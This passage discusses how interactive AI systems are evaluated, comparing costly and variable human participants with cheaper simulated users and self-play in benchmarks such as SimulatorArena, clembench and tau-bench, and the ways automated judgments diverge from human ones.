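People are expensive and hard to standardise. In *SimulatorArena*, conversations with people cost $5.33 each for maths and $6.50 for documents, while the best simulated versions cost about ten cents. When two people used the same model to write on the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases, so a tester would need many participants to detect a small difference between two models.

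Schlangen and colleagues defend self-play in clembench on similar grounds. Because the games and their items are fixed, the designer controls what the test covers, other researchers can repeat it, and the cost is predictable. The rules also determine whether the players have succeeded.

Rules work less well for tasks that resemble ordinary life. In the τ-bench study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful, and that about a third of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may have missed some errors, and this version of τ-bench has known mistakes in its tasks, but customers care about more than the final state of a database. Letting the simulated customer judge wouldn't fix this, because GPT-5.1 in that role gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and whether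 they would use it again.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on many tasks with simulated users, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with human users, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order both times. Naous and colleagues likewise recommend simulation for finding flaws that affect many users, but not as a replacement for experts in fields such as law.

In 2023, Schlangen called play with human partners the "most informative" way to evaluate an interactive system. People can report both what the exchange was like and whether it reached its goal. He also noted that models can't learn an existing language from scratch by playing with each other, since at least one player must already be competent. His group later relied on self-play, which is compatible with this view because testing with people may be too expensive to repeat for every new model.

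Even human participants are an imperfect substitute for real users if they are only playing a role. A participant who accepts the wrong flight in a mock booking loses nothing, so they have less reason than a real traveller to check the date or dispute a fee. To see how models deal with people who must live with the result, researchers need to study real use, though they then cannot control what people ask for.
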